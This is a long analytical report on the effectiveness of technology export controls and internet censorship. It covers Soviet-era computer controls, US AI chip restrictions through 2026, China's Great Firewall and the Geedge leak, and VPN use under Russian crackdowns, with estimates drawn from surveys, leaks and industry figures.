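The timing also suggests that the main causes were internal. Soviet engineers had a modern digital computer working in 1951, only two years after Britain, but then fell far behind. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) describes how Soviet leaders in this period saw little use for computers beyond scientific calculation. The government restricted its own specialists' travel and acquired less Western technology than it could have. East Germany and Hungary faced the same CoCom rules but had more contact with the West, and Goodman thought some Eastern European allies might have had more computing capability per person than the Soviet Union.

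In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc began to build Ryad, a family of computers that could run programs written for the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Ryad gave the bloc access to software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. The West had no practical way to withhold the programs or manuals, because thousands of IBM's customers already had them.

But a country that copies machines has to wait for the originals. Soviet factories delivered each of the first two generations of Ryad computers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 report by a US National Academies panel, suggests that relying on outdated Western designs may have preserved or even widened the Soviet lag.

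But copying can't explain how the Soviet Union first fell behind. Its own Ural-10 series, which appeared in 1965, resembled IBM machines from about 1960. Goodman doubted that Soviet factories made more than 1,000 Ural-10 machines, while IBM built over 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

The controls probably had the most effect on production equipment. In 1971 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union badly wanted Western technology for mass-producing integrated circuits, and that CoCom and American rules had so far kept it from getting any. But the equipment alone might not have been enough. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of a type of computer memory a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than 8 million bits, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed this to poor Soviet metals,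 not to the Japanese equipment. This is only one factory, but it suggests that the Soviet Union would have lagged even with free access to Western machines.

Soviet agents also evaded the controls on a large scale. A KGB officer gave French intelligence documents showing that about 70% of the items the Soviet Union acquired in the West were subject to export controls. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, ran more than 75 companies at one point. In 1983 he used some of them to try to send seven advanced American computers to the Soviet Union, but Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment.

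Soviet organisations often wasted what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer. The National Academies panel doubted that a few smuggled machines mattered much, because copying a chip requires a production line that can make it. Equipment used to make other equipment was the exception. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled machine tools that made Soviet submarines quieter.

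Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, judged that Cold War controls on high-performance computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations". That seems fair for supercomputers, which few companies made and Soviet agents rarely obtained. Most of the Soviet lag in ordinary computers would probably have existed without CoCom, but there is no comparable period without controls to test this against.

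### Why the thresholds kept rising

By the 1980s, companies around the world were making millions of personal computers, and governments could no longer control them all. They needed a way to separate supercomputers from the rest. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of about ten machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a performance measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor, the formula was

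MTOPS = R × (1/3 + L/96)

R is the highest number of operations the processor can do each second, in millions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A processor that does 300 million operations a second scores 300 if the numbers are 64 bits long and 200 if they are 32 bits long. The measure did not account for how fast a computer could fetch data from memory, which often limits its speed in practice.

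The government repeatedly raised the limit. The table's limits from 1996 onward applied to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

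(Military buyers faced lower limits until 2000: 2,000 MTOPS from 1996, then 6,500.)

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. It had to keep rising because ordinary computers were improving quickly. In 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1994 rules would have treated them as supercomputers. American engineers had designed the F-22, then their most advanced fighter, on a machine that scored only 958.

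Goodman and colleagues concluded that a threshold could make sense only if it was above the level at which computers were too common to control and below the level that important military work required. In mid-1995 they put the lower of these levels at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 and a group of military operations at about 10,000, so a threshold in between was still possible.

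They expected that room to disappear quickly. They forecast that computers of 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by late 1996 or 1997, and computers of over 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. After that, they expected that no enforceable threshold would keep those tasks out of reach. GAO, Congress's auditor, complained that officials raised the limits based on which computers were widely available, without properly assessing what a foreign military could do with them.

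Buyers could also connect several permitted computers into a more powerful cluster. Others evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licence, and Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. By January 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers.

The thresholds of the 1990s protected specific tasks, such as designing a fighter, and the computing power needed for a given design stays the same from year to year. But developers of the most advanced AI models have generally used more computing power over time. A chip control can therefore keep a rival behind the leaders even as ordinary chips improve, although any particular level of AI capability still becomes cheaper to reach.

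### The chip controls since 2022

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with the H800. It calculated as fast as Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. The government extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

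Later policy was less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), it later allowed China to buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, with a 25% tariff.

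The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls again. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, even for use outside China, but many rented them from foreign data centres. The rule requires a licence to export chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

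The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the limit.

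A Chinese company can't easily avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several sites, because the rule counts chips together when their data centres work as a single system. But a company can run a finished model on many small, unconnected groups of chips, so the rule should hinder training more than everyday use. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos to customers.

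The rule adds a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies are exempt if exporters report the transactions. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

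### Did the chip controls reduce China's computing power?

Export controls probably did slow the spread of computers and chips, though nobody has a good count of the chips in China. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies had reasons to hide what they owned. American companies were also spending far more on AI, so export controls can't account for the whole difference.

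China could not quickly replace the missing chips with its own. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have made millions of high-end AI chips for Huawei despite the restrictions.

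The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is large compared with what Huawei could make, but smaller than the roughly 200,000 chips that Elon Musk's xAI had in a single data centre in early 2025.

Foreign data centres may have been a bigger gap. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that the company Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If each chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips, but nobody has shown how many of them Chinese companies used.

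These leaks weakened the controls, but they also suggest that the controls made chips scarcer. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to buy smuggled chips if they could have got enough legally.

### What does the narrow gap between models show?

Critics of the controls often point to how good Chinese models are. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite three years of restrictions. They note that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets developers choose among many companies' models, and its users often care about price, so these figures show that Chinese models are popular and cheap but don't establish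 that they are as good as the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

A gap of seven months doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies might have caught up completely, or they might have been seven months behind anyway.

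Even a severe shortage of chips could cause a fairly short delay. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year. A company with half the chips it would otherwise have had could then reach the same result about seven and a half months later. The threefold figure is an assumption, and faster progress would shorten the delay. Chinese companies can also learn from American research and from the outputs of American models, which chip controls don't prevent.

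The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most common example of success despite the controls. Chatham House attributes its low costs to better memory management and training data rather than access to the best chips. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Together, those chips would score about 32 million units, almost three times the new limit for rented computing power. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the 2022 rule had a large gap, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies could do under a rule without that gap.

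Comparing the best models also doesn't show all the effects of a chip shortage. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if its best model is nearly as good as an American one.

The controls may also have helped China's chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government discouraged AI companies from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not trying to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. China could equally have been responding sensibly to a supplier whose government had changed the rules several times in four years. Either way, Chinese companies now have fewer advanced chips than they want because of their own government's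 policy as well as American rules.

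## How well does China's firewall hold?

The basic aim of China's internet censorship, like that of Soviet jamming, is to keep foreign news and opinion from the public. But Chinese companies need the internet to trade and write software, so China filters its foreign connections instead of cutting them. People usually call the filter the Great Firewall, though much of the system consists of laws, licences and pressure on companies.

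### How the filter works

When someone opens a website, their computer first looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a kind of directory, and gets back the numeric address of a server. It then connects to that address. Filtering equipment on China's networks can interfere with either step.

The firewall can discard all traffic to addresses on a blocklist, but this also blocks any other sites on the same server, and there may be many. It can also filter by site name, which spares those other sites. To do this, it either answers the DNS lookup with a false address or reads the name that most encrypted connections reveal at the start and cuts the connection. But encryption hides which page a visitor wants, so the censors have to block all of an encrypted site or none of it.

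VPNs and most other tools for getting past these blocks send traffic through a server abroad, called a relay, so the censors' main task is to find relays. Batke and Edelson's *Evading the Locknet* describes how the censors got better at finding them. In 2009 they copied the public list of relays for the anonymity network Tor. By 2016 they were downloading each new version of Tor's software and blocking the addresses inside it before anyone in China could use them.

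Since at least 2011 the system has also searched automatically for unlisted relays. It looks for patterns such as data that seem too random to be ordinary traffic. Sometimes it blocks an address on that evidence alone. Other times it first connects to the suspected relay, posing as a user, and checks how the server responds. These tests come from so many changing addresses that an operator who tried to ignore them all would risk turning away real users.

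A leak in September 2025 let outsiders inspect some of the equipment. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu) describes over 500 gigabytes of files from a state laboratory and from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. Ablove, Walker and colleagues built a working copy of Geedge's main product (*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, 2026). They found quirks, such as the way the product generates random numbers, that let them recognise it on the live internet.

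*Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Geedge's code matched only one of the three known systems that send false DNS answers. Geedge is therefore probably one of several suppliers. The code was also poor in places, and in one case upgrading a database made a core program restart. The firewall seems to depend less on brilliant engineering than its reputation suggests.

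### The rules around the filter

Most people in China never try to bypass the filter with a VPN because VPNs are hard to find. App stores on the mainland are allowed to offer only government-approved VPNs. During the 2022 Winter Olympics, the skier Eileen Gu wrote on Instagram, which China blocks, that anyone could download a VPN for free from the App Store. A Chinese user replied that this was "technically and practically forbidden".

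Since about 2010 the censors have also made a special effort to remove information about circumvention tools. Even a tool that works perfectly will attract few users if nobody can find it by searching.

Chinese platforms have to censor what their users post and register users under their real names, so the government can leave much of the daily work to companies that depend on its goodwill.

Batke and Edelson write that the vast majority of people who get past the firewall never suffer serious harm. Prison sentences and fines of a million renminbi (about $140,000) are extremely rare. But the authorities choose whom to punish somewhat arbitrarily, so no user can be sure of being safe.

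### What it costs to block

In the 2000s, the firewall used simple blocks, which a foreign site could evade by changing its name or address whenever the censors blocked the old one. As the firewall improved, it stopped most tools built to get around it, and users moved to services that the government was reluctant to block.

*Collateral Freedom* (Robinson, Yu and An, 2013) surveyed 1,175 people in China who used tools to get around the firewall. The most popular tool was GoAgent, which ran on Google's cloud servers. China could have stopped it by blocking those servers, but that would also have cut off Gmail and other software that companies in China relied on. VPNs were the second most popular, and multinational companies used the same technology to reach their headquarters. Freegate, a tool designed for circumvention, had three times as many former users as current ones. Tor had lost about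 85% of its users in China.

The sample was far from random. The researchers invited 51 people they knew and asked them to pass the survey on, and two of them recruited 77% of all respondents. Nearly 90% of respondents were men, and most were students or worked in information technology. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how common each tool was, but it still helps show which kinds of tools lasted. These were ones that China could not block without hurting its own businesses. Collateral cost is the harm a state does to its own economy or public by blocking something.

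In January 2013 China briefly blocked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, probably because of something a few users had posted. The site encrypted its traffic, so the censors could not block only the offending pages. Chinese programmers protested, and the government restored access to the whole site.

But the government was willing to accept considerable collateral damage. It blocked Google's main servers for a day when the Communist Party's congress opened in November 2012, and began disrupting commercial VPNs around the same time. In a 2012 survey of 325 American executives in Hong Kong, 72% said that slow or unstable internet access made it harder to do business in China.

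In 2014 the government blocked nearly all of Google's services, and GoAgent lost its protection as a result. By then Chinese companies offered their own search engines, email and maps, so losing Google did less harm than it once would have. A state can reduce the collateral damage of a block by making sure a substitute exists first.

Domain fronting also relied on the collateral damage that blocking would cause. An app such as the messenger Signal addressed its traffic to a large cloud company and encrypted the real destination. The company's servers decrypted the destination and forwarded the traffic, while the censors saw only the name of a company they did not want to block. In 2018 Google and Amazon stopped forwarding such traffic, and some observers attribute this to pressure from Russia. The prospect of collateral damage had deterred the censors, but it gave the cloud companies no reason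 to keep forwarding the traffic.

### From the 2017 crackdown to 2026

In early 2015 the government interfered with Astrill and several other commercial VPNs, as ChinaFile's *Is China’s Internet Becoming an Intranet?* (2015) describes. A larger crackdown on Chinese and foreign VPNs began in 2017. Apple and Amazon also limited their customers' access to VPNs in China, according to The Star's *China's web users fear losing tools to bypass 'Great Firewall'* (2017).

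Enforcement then rose and fell with political events. Fortune (2020) interviewed a man in Guangzhou whose VPN stopped working for a week early in the coronavirus outbreak.

The government became much stricter in 2026. Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* relays leaked or reported papers about a multi-department campaign that began in early April. A technology company in Suzhou received notice that officials would cut unapproved connections at once, without the usual time to fix violations. Chinascope also reports that companies in Shaanxi province received an order banning all overseas traffic. Taken literally, the order would cut them off from foreign customers, so enforcement was probably looser. LetsVPN, a well-known circumvention tool, announced that it would stop operating in mainland China at the end of April, according to Human Rights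 in China.

Universities joined in that autumn. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026), a timeline based on posts by a popular X account, reports that a college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan (about $24,000) contract for a system that could list each account's visits to sites such as the BBC and recognise at least 200 black-market VPN services. A student in Zhejiang reported being called in for questioning after visiting, without a VPN, the websites of an English test and of the Australian and New Zealand immigration services. The college's contract is firmer evidence than the student's post, but neither shows how common such monitoring is.

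In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security also published a draft cybercrime law with heavier penalties. According to *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026), police could fine people up to 500,000 renminbi (about $72,500) for making or supplying circumvention tools, even if they earned nothing from it, and could detain people for up to 15 days without a court hearing. Companies that failed to block illegal information could be fined up to 5 million renminbi. Nie reads the draft as a complete ban on VPNs, but it forbids the "illegal" production and use of such tools, which may leave room for approved ones. Nie expected the law to pass by late 2027.

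### How many people get past it?

The Chinese government publishes no figures on circumvention. Batke and Edelson cite estimates from 2015 and 2018 that about 30% of China's internet users had circumvention tools, and one from 2022 that put the share at about 3%. They warn that such estimates often rely on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method.

If these figures are right, the 2017 crackdown cut the use of circumvention tools by nine-tenths, which is hard to believe. China had roughly 800 million internet users in 2018 and just over a billion in 2022, so the number of people using these tools would have fallen from about 240 million to about 30 million in four years.

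The early estimates were probably too high. China had about 600 million internet users in 2015, so 30% would have been 180 million people. A news agency report in August 2017, before the crackdown had taken full effect, put the number of VPN users only in the tens of millions. The Berkman Center's estimate for heavily filtering countries around 2010 was also low, at no more than 3%.

Different definitions of a user may explain part of the gap. Robinson and colleagues pointed out that many people reach blocked pages by following a link that passes through a relay, without knowing that they have bypassed the firewall. A survey that includes these people will find many more users than one that counts only people with circumvention software installed.

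Companies' user counts can show trends better than surveys from different pollsters. Lantern, a free circumvention tool, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million by the start of 2025. Even at 4 million, it reached only about 0.4% of China's internet users, and many of the people it lost may have switched to other tools. Voice of America reported that use of circumvention tools doubled in 2023, which would have brought it to about 6% if the 2022 estimate was right.

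One provider interviewed for *Bridging Barriers* (Xue, Ablove and colleagues, 2024) gave a likely reason for such falls: once a tool becomes widely known, the censors notice it and block it.

### What the leaked traffic data show

The Geedge leak also contains records of real internet traffic. In 2022 and 2023 the company tested its equipment on the three largest internet providers' networks in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has sent many Uyghurs to detention camps. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analysed weekly reports on two of the three providers from January to July 2023. The reports counted how many IP addresses connected to each of a list of foreign services, most of which China blocked.

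About 154,000 addresses connected to the listed services on an average day. Someone who used both Google and WhatsApp could appear twice in that total, so Batke and Edelson counted only the most popular service, Google, which had about 48,000 addresses. They assumed the two providers carried about half of the region's traffic, so they doubled the figure and rounded it up to 100,000 people. This is 0.4% of Xinjiang's 25 million residents, and they treat it as a minimum for daily VPN use.

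The number of people who used Google could be lower than 48,000. The 48,000 addresses each exchanged an average of 1.7 megabytes a day with Google, less than a single search can use, and Batke and Edelson suspect that most of these connections failed. One person can also connect from several addresses.

But the method misses anyone who used a black-market VPN, because Geedge could not see where that traffic went. Batke and Edelson think the successful connections in the reports mostly came from people on government-approved VPNs, which let the authorities see which sites they visit. Counting all 154,000 addresses instead of only Google's, and doubling them in the same way, would give 1.2% of residents.

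For an upper limit, they used the share of traffic that went to or came from abroad, which averaged just over 4%. VPNs could therefore have carried at most about 4% of the traffic in the reports. (They also write that the listed services made up 0.004% of all traffic. But those services made up just under 1% of foreign traffic, and 1% of 4% is 0.04%.)

The share of people who use VPNs can be higher than VPNs' share of traffic, because most VPN users also use Chinese apps. If all foreign traffic went through VPNs and users sent half of their traffic abroad, 8% of people could be users. If they sent only a fifth abroad, the share could be 20%. But not all foreign traffic goes through VPNs. If VPNs carried a quarter of it and users sent a fifth of their traffic abroad, about 5% of people would be users. The data therefore fit Batke and Edelson's conclusion that the share is in the low single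 digits, but don't rule out a somewhat higher share.

Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure VPN use. The authorities there have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones, so fear probably keeps VPN use lower than in the rest of China. A software engineer in Guangdong can use a VPN to share code with much less risk. But the filter seems to have worked similarly across the country. Batke and Edelson argue that even if VPN use elsewhere was two or three times as high, it would probably still be below 10%.

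It seems most likely that a few per cent of China's internet users, or tens of millions of people, get around the firewall. That is far below the audience of Western radio in the Soviet Union or satellite television in Iran.

In late May and early June 2023, the number of WhatsApp users in the Xinjiang data rose by several orders of magnitude, mostly on one provider's network. Batke and Edelson suspect that a new tool worked briefly or that a technical change let WhatsApp through. Even then, WhatsApp made up only about 0.1% of all traffic.

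They take the surge as a sign of latent demand, and it does suggest that the block had stopped people who wanted to use WhatsApp. But few people would have discovered and installed a dangerous app that quickly, so many of the new users probably had it already. Many people in Xinjiang also have relatives abroad, which makes WhatsApp unusually valuable there. We therefore can't infer from the surge how many people in the rest of China would use foreign services if the government unblocked them.

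### Why so few people need to be stopped

The firewall has held up better than jamming or bans on satellite dishes, largely because most people in China have little everyday use for what it blocks. In the Xinjiang data, the five most popular Chinese apps had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones and carried 1,000 times as much traffic. The blocks explain some of that difference, but Chinese apps also offer messaging, video, shopping and search in forms people like.

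Substitution works especially well for messaging, because an app is only useful if other people are on it. One user of circumvention tools persuaded their parents to join a family chat on Signal, but found it hard to keep using an app for just three people when everyone else was on WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app. The mother disliked censorship but wasn't motivated to get round it. In a 2015 survey, about a fifth of Chinese internet users didn't know that foreign sites such as Google were inaccessible. In an experiment with students in Beijing, free access to blocked sites also changed little on its own.

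Foreign companies can reach their headquarters through approved VPNs, so the government can block other VPNs with less damage to trade. Robinson and colleagues predicted in 2013 that the government would learn to separate business traffic from other traffic, and it has largely done so. Companies that use approved VPNs give up privacy, because the authorities can probably monitor the connections.

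The government has also tolerated some small-scale evasion of the firewall. Black-market VPN services, known as "airports", charge about $2 to $26 a month, and some have had tens of thousands of customers. Some people may not know that they use one, because they just bought a box that lets them watch Netflix. Closing every airport would take a lot of work, and the censors seem to concentrate on the larger ones, so the tools that survive tend to be small, obscure and somewhat unreliable. That is enough to put off most people. The college in Yiwu that wanted to recognise 200 airports may be a sign that the government is becoming less tolerant.

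### Selling the firewall abroad

Geedge also sells its equipment to other governments. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) names Kazakhstan as Geedge's first foreign customer, followed by Ethiopia in about 2021 and Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. Internet providers install the equipment, and Geedge's staff in China help run it remotely. Once Geedge has tested new features in China, it can send them to customers in software updates, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

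Pakistan's firewall first used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Sandvine left in 2023 under American pressure, and the Chinese company Geedge took over and built on the equipment Sandvine left behind. Pakistan could replace a Western supplier with a Chinese one, which is a clear example of foreign availability. Inkstick reports that the firewall can inspect and block up to two million connections at once, but that figure describes its capacity, not how many people it keeps from blocked sites.

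The best evidence of results comes from Myanmar, where Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and several VPNs, and developed a way to find the servers behind Psiphon, a popular circumvention app. Measurements by OONI, a project that tests internet blocking around the world, showed that access to Psiphon was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025, according to a research summary published by Lantern. Nobody knows how many Psiphon users found another tool.

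In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the leaked files. They ran tests that confirmed blocking in China, Myanmar and Pakistan, and found nearly 300,000 blocked names missing from the two lists researchers use most often, according to Lantern. Earlier studies had therefore missed a large part of what these governments block.

Even with the new equipment, both governments still used the cruder method of shutting down the internet. Myanmar's military government ordered 74 shutdowns in 2024, and the campaign group Access Now recorded 21 in Pakistan. Some of Myanmar's shutdowns were meant to hide killings during the civil war, which a filter on foreign sites could not have done. Both governments also lack domestic platforms like China's, which grew up over many years behind the firewall and which Geedge can't sell them. People in Myanmar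 who lose WhatsApp and Signal have no local equivalent of WeChat to use instead.

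## Have VPN crackdowns in Russia and Iran reduced use?

Russia and Iran blocked the main foreign platforms after tens of millions of their people had come to rely on them, whereas China did so before most of its people were online. The Russian and Iranian governments then had to fight VPNs too. In Russia, which has better surveys than Iran, the share of adults who use a VPN rose by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

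### How Russia tightened control

Russia's first VPN law took effect in November 2017. It let people keep their VPNs but required VPN providers to block the same sites that Russian internet companies had to block, as Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) explains. Several internet providers had been including ways to get around blocks in their block notices, and the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, banned this in 2018. Roskomnadzor also tried and failed to block the messaging app Telegram that year. A 2019 law then made every telecoms operator install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls.

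Few Russians had much reason to get round the blocks until 2022. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and independent news sites but left YouTube and Telegram open. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, considers leaving them open a miscalculation, because the blocked outlets used them to teach their audiences about VPNs. Russians installed VPN apps ten times as often in 2022 as in 2021.

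| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Roskomnadzor blocks many VPN services and gets some removed from Apple's App Store. |
| 2024 | The government bans publicity for ways round blocks, slows YouTube and blocks the messaging app Viber. |
| 2025 | Advertising a VPN brings fines, and using one becomes an aggravating factor in some crimes. Mobile internet shutdowns become routine. |
| Early 2026 | Roskomnadzor blocks Telegram almost completely. Large Russian sites start refusing visitors who use VPNs. |
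| Autumn 2026 | A new wave of VPN blocking follows the parliamentary election. |

Russia had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026. But the early blocks mostly removed foreign VPNs designed for privacy, such as Windscribe, and Russian programmers who had emigrated replaced them with tools designed to evade blocking. Many of these use VLESS, a protocol that makes a VPN connection look like an ordinary visit to an encrypted website. An add-on called REALITY forwards a censor's test connections to a genuine website, so the censor sees nothing unusual. Kolomychenko writes in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026) that Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, has no way to counter this and that its equipment is reportedly near capacity.

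The Russian government set Roskomnadzor a target of blocking VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030 but did not make clear what that would mean. Its draft budget for the next three years includes 60 billion rubles for filtering, which is about 140 rubles, or roughly two dollars, per resident per year. In late September 2026, ten VPN services told the news outlet Verstka that they had faced tighter restrictions within a single week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

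### How many Russians use a VPN?

The best series on VPN use in Russia comes from the Levada Center, an independent pollster that interviews about 1,600 adults in their homes. Levada asked the same question in *Internet, social networks and VPN* (2022), *The audience of Internet users, social networks, messengers and VPN services* (2024) and *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025).

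| March of | Use a VPN regularly | Use one sometimes | Total | Had never heard of VPNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 13% | 23% | 46% |
| 2024 | 11% | 14% | 25% | 37% |
| 2025 | 20% | 16% | 36% | 32% |

The 2022 interviews took place a few weeks after the first wartime blocks, so they don't show how many people used VPNs before the war. The change from 2022 to 2024 is within the margin of error. The crackdown of 2023 therefore neither reduced use noticeably nor increased it. The 11-point rise in the following year is far too large to be chance, and it came after the government slowed YouTube. (Levada's 2025 text gives the rise as 13 points, which matches the 2022 figure and not the 2024 one.)

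Surveys by other pollsters show that use continued to rise in 2026. *Worse than drones* (Svetlov and Koneva, 2026) reports surveys by the independent project ExtremeScan, in which the share of internet users with a VPN rose from 27% in September 2025 to 36% in March 2026. Levada's figure for March 2025 was higher, at 36% of all adults, or about 43% of adults who regularly went online. The gap between that and ExtremeScan's 27% six months later probably reflects different methods rather than a fall in use, since nothing else suggests that a third of users gave up VPNs over that summer.

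In a March telephone poll, ACF (2026), the organisation founded by the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, found that 13% of respondents used VPNs regularly and 27% occasionally. ACF is not a neutral source, but its total of 40% is close to the results of the other polls. Russian Field, another independent pollster, found in April that over half of people aged 18 to 45 admitted to using a VPN. About 40% of adults seems a reasonable estimate of VPN use in spring 2026, though perhaps only a third to a half of them used one regularly.

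Download counts suggest a much larger change than surveys do. Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). In ExtremeScan's surveys, the share of users rose by a third in six months. The figures differ because people replace a VPN when it stops working, and many keep several as backups. A rise in downloads can even mean that blocking is working, at least for a while. The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026) quotes a representative of VPN providers who said that Roskomnadzor has no count of users either, because if it could see every VPN connection it could block them.

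### What happened to the blocked services

VPN use rose, but the audiences of blocked services fell, often by half or more. The table combines the Levada Center's 2024 report with its *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Service | Adults who used it before | Adults who used it after |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 9% (2021) | 1% (March 2024) |
| Instagram | 31% (2021) | 14% (March 2024) |
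| Viber | 23% (September 2024) | 6% (March 2025) |
| YouTube | 37% (March 2024) | 21% (March 2025) |

Instagram and YouTube are still among the most popular sites in Russia, which Kolomychenko takes as the best sign of how well Russians have learned to use VPNs. But most of Instagram's Russian users and more than four in ten of YouTube's had stopped using the sites, or had stopped telling interviewers that they did.

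Early polling on a block's effect can be misleading, as it was for Telegram in Russia. In the second half of March 2026, when up to 80% of attempts to reach Telegram were failing, 49% of people polled by Levada said they read its news channels at least weekly, only four points fewer than a year earlier, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026). But the share naming Telegram channels as a news source fell by more than half, from 28% in February to 13% in July, according to Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). The two questions differ, so the 49% and 13% aren't directly comparable.

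Russians also used messaging apps less often before they quit them. www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026) cites an advertising group's figures showing that Telegram's daily audience fell by 49% between January and May 2026, to 40 million, and WhatsApp's by 43%, to 26 million. Telegram's monthly audience fell much less. It was 95.7 million in February, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* (2026), and in June it was below the 86.2 million of Max, the state-backed messenger that overtook it. Soviet jamming had a similar effect in 1980, when about half of listeners tuned in less often.

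The block may also have driven away more pro-government readers than independent ones, leaving Telegram with a smaller audience that is more hostile to the Kremlin. CEPA cites early data in which independent news outlets lost 12% to 16% of their Telegram traffic, while pro-government channels lost as much as 40%. This makes sense if people who want forbidden news will put up with a VPN and people who want official news can get it on television.

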